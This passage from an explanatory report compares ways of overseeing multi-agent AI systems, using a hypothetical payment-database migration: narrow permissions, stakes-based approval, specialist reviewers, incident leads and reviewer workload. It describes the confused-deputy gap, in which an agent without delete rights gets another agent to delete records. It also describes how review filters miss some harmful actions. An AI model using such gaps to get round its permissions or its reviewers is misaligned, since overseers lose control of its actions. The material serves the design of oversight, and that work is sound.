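In the payment migration, the orchestrator could have permission to read the old database and write to the new one, but not to delete anything. Subagent 17 would have permission only to read the customer records in its own batch and write them to the new database. That permission would expire at six in the morning. No agent would have a standing permission to delete. Once the database owner approved a deletion, the system would issue a permission for that batch alone, valid for ten minutes. Tomašev and colleagues call this just-in-time access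 and recommend it for high-stakes work, while agents doing routine, reversible work can keep standing permissions.

One way to build this is with tokens that carry their own restrictions. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a token that grants read-only access to one folder. Each agent in a chain can add restrictions before passing the token on, so access can narrow at each step. They also suggest limiting which permissions an agent may grant. For instance, an orchestrator might be good at moving records but have no basis for judging which other agents should have access to them.

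Narrow permissions still leave a gap known as the *confused deputy*. An agent without permission to do something asks another agent that has it, and the second agent complies. If the company has one cleanup agent that can delete records, for example, subagent 17 can get records deleted by asking it. Reid and colleagues warn that language models are especially prone to this because developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind a request. They recommend checking at every sensitive action, rather than once at the beginning, whether a person with the right authority approved it, and checking again after a delay or a handover.

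Permissions can also shrink during the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic *circuit breakers* that cancel an agent's tokens, and those of every agent below it, when monitoring detects suspicious behavior. These breakers respond at machine speed, but a false alarm could halt half the migration.

Neither group of researchers tested these designs. Both offer frameworks, and Reid and colleagues explicitly leave each organization to choose among the controls. Tomašev and colleagues add that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has no built-in way to restrict a tool to certain operations, so companies have to add that themselves. Narrow permissions keep a mistake from spreading, but someone still has to find the mistake. Subagent 17, for example, needs permission to write the records in its batch, and it can drop refunds while staying within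 that permission.

### Sorting actions by their stakes

Besides narrowing permissions, approval by stakes requires deciding which actions a person should review. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a procedure in which software first blocks any prohibited actions, then allows those on a list of actions that need no approval, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on whether someone can undo an action and how much damage it could do.

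*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common variant in which agents run freely until a particular signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. Companies can attach a check to almost any event, including when an agent starts a subagent, which would be a good time to check the permissions it passes on. People can also do more than approve or reject an action. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who changes an action's details before it runs.

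The workload becomes manageable. Suppose that 24 of the 1,200 actions each hour are high-stakes and that a proper review of one takes three minutes. Two reviewers would then share 72 minutes of work an hour, so each would be busy 60% of the time, below the 70% limit. They would also have nine times as long for each action as the people who approve everything.

This depends on the filter that picks out the 24 high-stakes actions each hour. If it catches 90% of them, it misses about 19 of the 192 that come up in eight hours, and those go ahead without review. It will also wrongly flag some routine actions. If it flags 1% of them, the reviewers get about 12 extra cases an hour, which keeps each of them busy 83% of the time, and the company needs a third reviewer.

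Even so, approval by stakes would probably stop more harmful actions than full approval. If the filter catches 90% of harmful actions and a reviewer with three minutes recognizes 80% of those, together they stop 72%. The paid testers in Anthropic's trial caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, though they were doing a different task.

A filter's quality is hard to judge because people disagree about which actions are risky. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labeled 125 agent actions with only moderate agreement (0.52, where 1 is perfect). A filter that catches 90% of the actions one reviewer considers high-stakes may therefore catch noticeably fewer of those another does. The rules can also be so coarse that they delay safe actions, or so detailed that they take a lot of work to maintain. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that people probably contribute most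 at decision points and anomalies, but that nobody knows the right threshold, particularly for someone who supervises many agents at once.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they refuse. Above that limit, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. This rule makes sense for the payment company because its deletions can wait. It also prevents reviewers from speeding up to match the agents' pace, which is what usually happens.

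The biggest weakness of approval by stakes is that it may send a serious action to someone who knows nothing about it. At 2:10 a.m., subagent 17's deletion would correctly count as irreversible and go to the operator. With three minutes, the operator could open the records and see that some refunds were missing from the new database. But an operator who had never heard of paired refunds might well believe the missing ones were duplicates.

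### Specialists and an incident lead

Specialist authority addresses that weakness. The request to delete payment records goes to the database owner, whichever of the 39 subagents makes it, so the person who knows the records also has the power to decide. The checks are also more independent, because the database owner judges a batch by its records and the security lead judges the agents' behavior by their logins.

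The boundaries are hard to draw. In an example from Aquino's article, an employee asks an agent about parental leave. The agent explains the policy, works out whether the employee qualifies, suggests dates and files the request. If something goes wrong, the problem could belong to human resources, IT, compliance or whoever runs the leave process. James Cook, a consultant at IBM, told Aquino that the company has to make clear who is responsible. Similarly, with payment records, a refund that a customer disputes in court concerns both the database owner and the lawyer, and each may assume that the other is dealing with it, as the F-15 pilots and the radar crew did over Iraq.

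Dividing work by subject also makes it harder to share evenly. If 16 of the same 24 high-stakes actions an hour concern records, six concern access and two are business decisions, the database owner would be busy for 48 minutes of every hour, the security lead for 18 and the executive for six. On average they have plenty of time, but the database owner is busy 80% of the time and will fall behind. Two general reviewers could split the same work equally.

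Specialist oversight is also hard to staff at night. Filling one post around the clock takes at least 4.2 people who each work 40 hours a week (168/40), so three specialist posts would take about 13. Most companies will keep their specialists on call instead, so a question that comes up at 2:10 a.m. has to wait for someone to wake up, which is acceptable only if the work can pause safely.

The incident lead takes charge in emergencies, when there is no time to work out whose subject a problem falls under. In the payment company, the first of the four people to notice an emergency could take the role, as in the fire service, and keep it until someone else explicitly accepted it. The lead could stop all 40 agents and direct everyone's response, but would still need the database owner's consent before deletions resumed. The company would have to decide in advance what signals an emergency, such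 as a gap between the bank's total and the new database's, so that people don't have to debate whether there is one.

Of the four, specialist authority has the best record among people, if one accepts the evidence from aircraft carriers and fire departments, but it has almost no record with agents. It depends on someone noticing that authority needs to shift. An air traffic controller's colleagues can see that the controller is overloaded and come over to help, but forty agents heading for trouble look the same as forty agents working normally.

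### Organizations in a simulation

A computer model provides some evidence on how such structures behave under stress. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. *Maydays and Murphies* (Lin and Carley, 1992) simulated organizations with a similar job, each with nine analysts who had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, neutral or hostile. Each aircraft had nine features, such as speed and altitude, and each feature had three possible values. Every organization classified all 19,683 combinations (3⁹).

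Lin and Carley compared four structures: a manager who decided after hearing from the analysts, a vote among the analysts, a hierarchy with middle managers, and a *matrix*, in which analysts reported to more than one manager. They also varied how much of the information each analyst saw, how the analysts had learned the job and how complicated the task was, which gave 192 kinds of organization. They ran each under 20 sets of conditions, some with internal failures such as wrong data or absent analysts, for a total of 3,840 cases.

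No structure was best in every situation, but simple structures generally did better on simple tasks and complex structures on complex ones. Among organizations whose analysts learned from experience, a voting team in which each analyst saw different information had the highest average, at 66.8% correct (guessing gives 33.3%), and a team with a manager and overlapping information had the lowest, at 54.7%. But when features interacted and most aircraft were hostile, which Lin and Carley thought might be the most common situation in reality, voting teams did worst and a form of matrix structure did best, at 86%.

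Redundancy tended to lower performance, because it produced more disagreement and the layers of managers lost information. It helped slightly when the aircraft were hostile. This fits approval by stakes, which reserves overlapping checks for serious decisions.

The result for hostile aircraft needs some caution, however. When most aircraft were hostile, many of the experienced organizations identified every hostile one correctly. An organization that called every aircraft hostile would get the same perfect score, but it would also shoot down airliners. Lin and Carley found that organizations trained on mostly hostile aircraft could do worse than guessing when they faced friendly ones. Similarly, a company could catch every bad deletion by stopping all deletions, so it also has to count mistaken stops.

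Replacing trained analysts with new ones did the most harm to organizations that relied on experience and much less to those that followed written procedures. Procedures also reduced the differences between structures. If the database owner is on leave and a substitute is on call, written rules about refunds may matter more than the organization chart. But organizations that followed procedures were less accurate overall than those that relied on experience, at 54.6% against 59.9%.

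The matrix is the model's closest match to specialist authority, and the hierarchy is its closest match to a single director, but both comparisons are loose. The simulated analysts classified aircraft and didn't supervise anyone. The aircraft stayed still, so there was no time pressure. The analysts never got tired and no organization changed its structure partway through, so the model offers no evidence on fatigue or shifting authority, two of the things that matter most with agents.

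### The four compared

| Question | Full approval | Single director | Approval by stakes | Specialist authority | What the judgment rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does knowledge reach someone with authority in time? | Only if the approver happens to have it | Only if the orchestrator passes it on | If the filter flags the case and the reviewer knows the subject | Yes, once the specialist is awake | Inference from accidents among people |
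| Can people bear the workload? | No: ten people for 40 agents | Yes | Yes: two or three people | On average, but one specialist may have too much | Arithmetic with invented rates |
| Are the checks independent? | Barely: approvers see what the agents report | No: the orchestrator checks its own team | Partly: permissions don't depend on an agent's judgment | Mostly: specialists use different records | Inference from studies of correlated errors |
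| Does every handover have an owner? | Yes, until there are several approvers | On paper, through signed reports | Yes for access, less clearly for waiting cases | Not always, where subjects overlap | Inference |
| Can anyone stop the work? | Yes, one action at a time | Yes, if the stop reaches the subagents | Yes, and software can do it too | Yes, any specialist or the incident lead | Known mechanisms, untested in this comparison |
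| Can authority shift? | No | Hardly | The rules can tighten, but the same people decide | Yes, by design | Field studies of people, not of agents |

The workload row holds up best, because no plausible change in the rates would let one person approve everything that 40 agents do. The row on shifting authority is probably the weakest. It assumes that a practice that works among people who know one another will also work when they cannot see most of the activity.

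The case against a single director would be much weaker if orchestrators could reliably recognize gaps in their own knowledge. An orchestrator that noticed the unusual refunds and woke the database owner would cost less than every other arrangement and be faster than most. The experiments in which teams of models failed to follow their own expert are a reason not to count on this yet, though some of those models are now old.

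### Combining them

A company can combine these arrangements. It can use approval by stakes to determine which actions need a person's approval, and specialist authority to determine who that person is. An orchestrator can still manage the routine copying under both.

With the two combined, subagent 17 would copy its batch without asking anyone. It would drop the refunds, because no rule would prevent that. Its request to delete the old records would then wait until morning, because no agent could delete anything without the database owner's consent. At nine the owner would open the batch, notice that half of each paired refund was missing, and stop the other deletions, so the company would lose a few hours but no records.

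Delaying the deletion also makes earlier mistakes less serious. A refund dropped from a copy can be restored as long as the original exists. At PocketOS, a 48-hour delay would have had the same effect. Making its most dangerous step reversible may help a company more than a better filter would, because the delay also protects it from the 19 actions a night that the filter misses. A delay doesn't help with actions that can't wait or that take effect outside the company, such as a payment to the wrong person.

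Waiting only postpones the work. If 16 decisions an hour about records pile up for eight hours, the database owner arrives to find 128 of them, which would take 6.4 hours at three minutes each. The owner will be tempted to approve them in bulk, which would bring back the problems of full approval. The owner could start with the bank's total, which would show at once whether refunds were missing, and then look at one batch of each kind. The company could also let the agents finish only as many batches a night as the owner can properly read.

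Full approval can be useful after an emergency. Once the incident lead has stopped everything and the database owner has corrected the instructions, the company could restart four of the 40 agents and have one person approve each of their actions for an hour or two. If their batches are sound, the other agents can restart under the normal rules.

Every combination adds boundaries between responsibilities, and some cases will have no clear owner. The filter may classify an action as routine when the operator finds it strange, or the action may concern two specialists who are both asleep. A workable rule is to give unclaimed cases to whoever is on duty, who may stop the action but not approve it.
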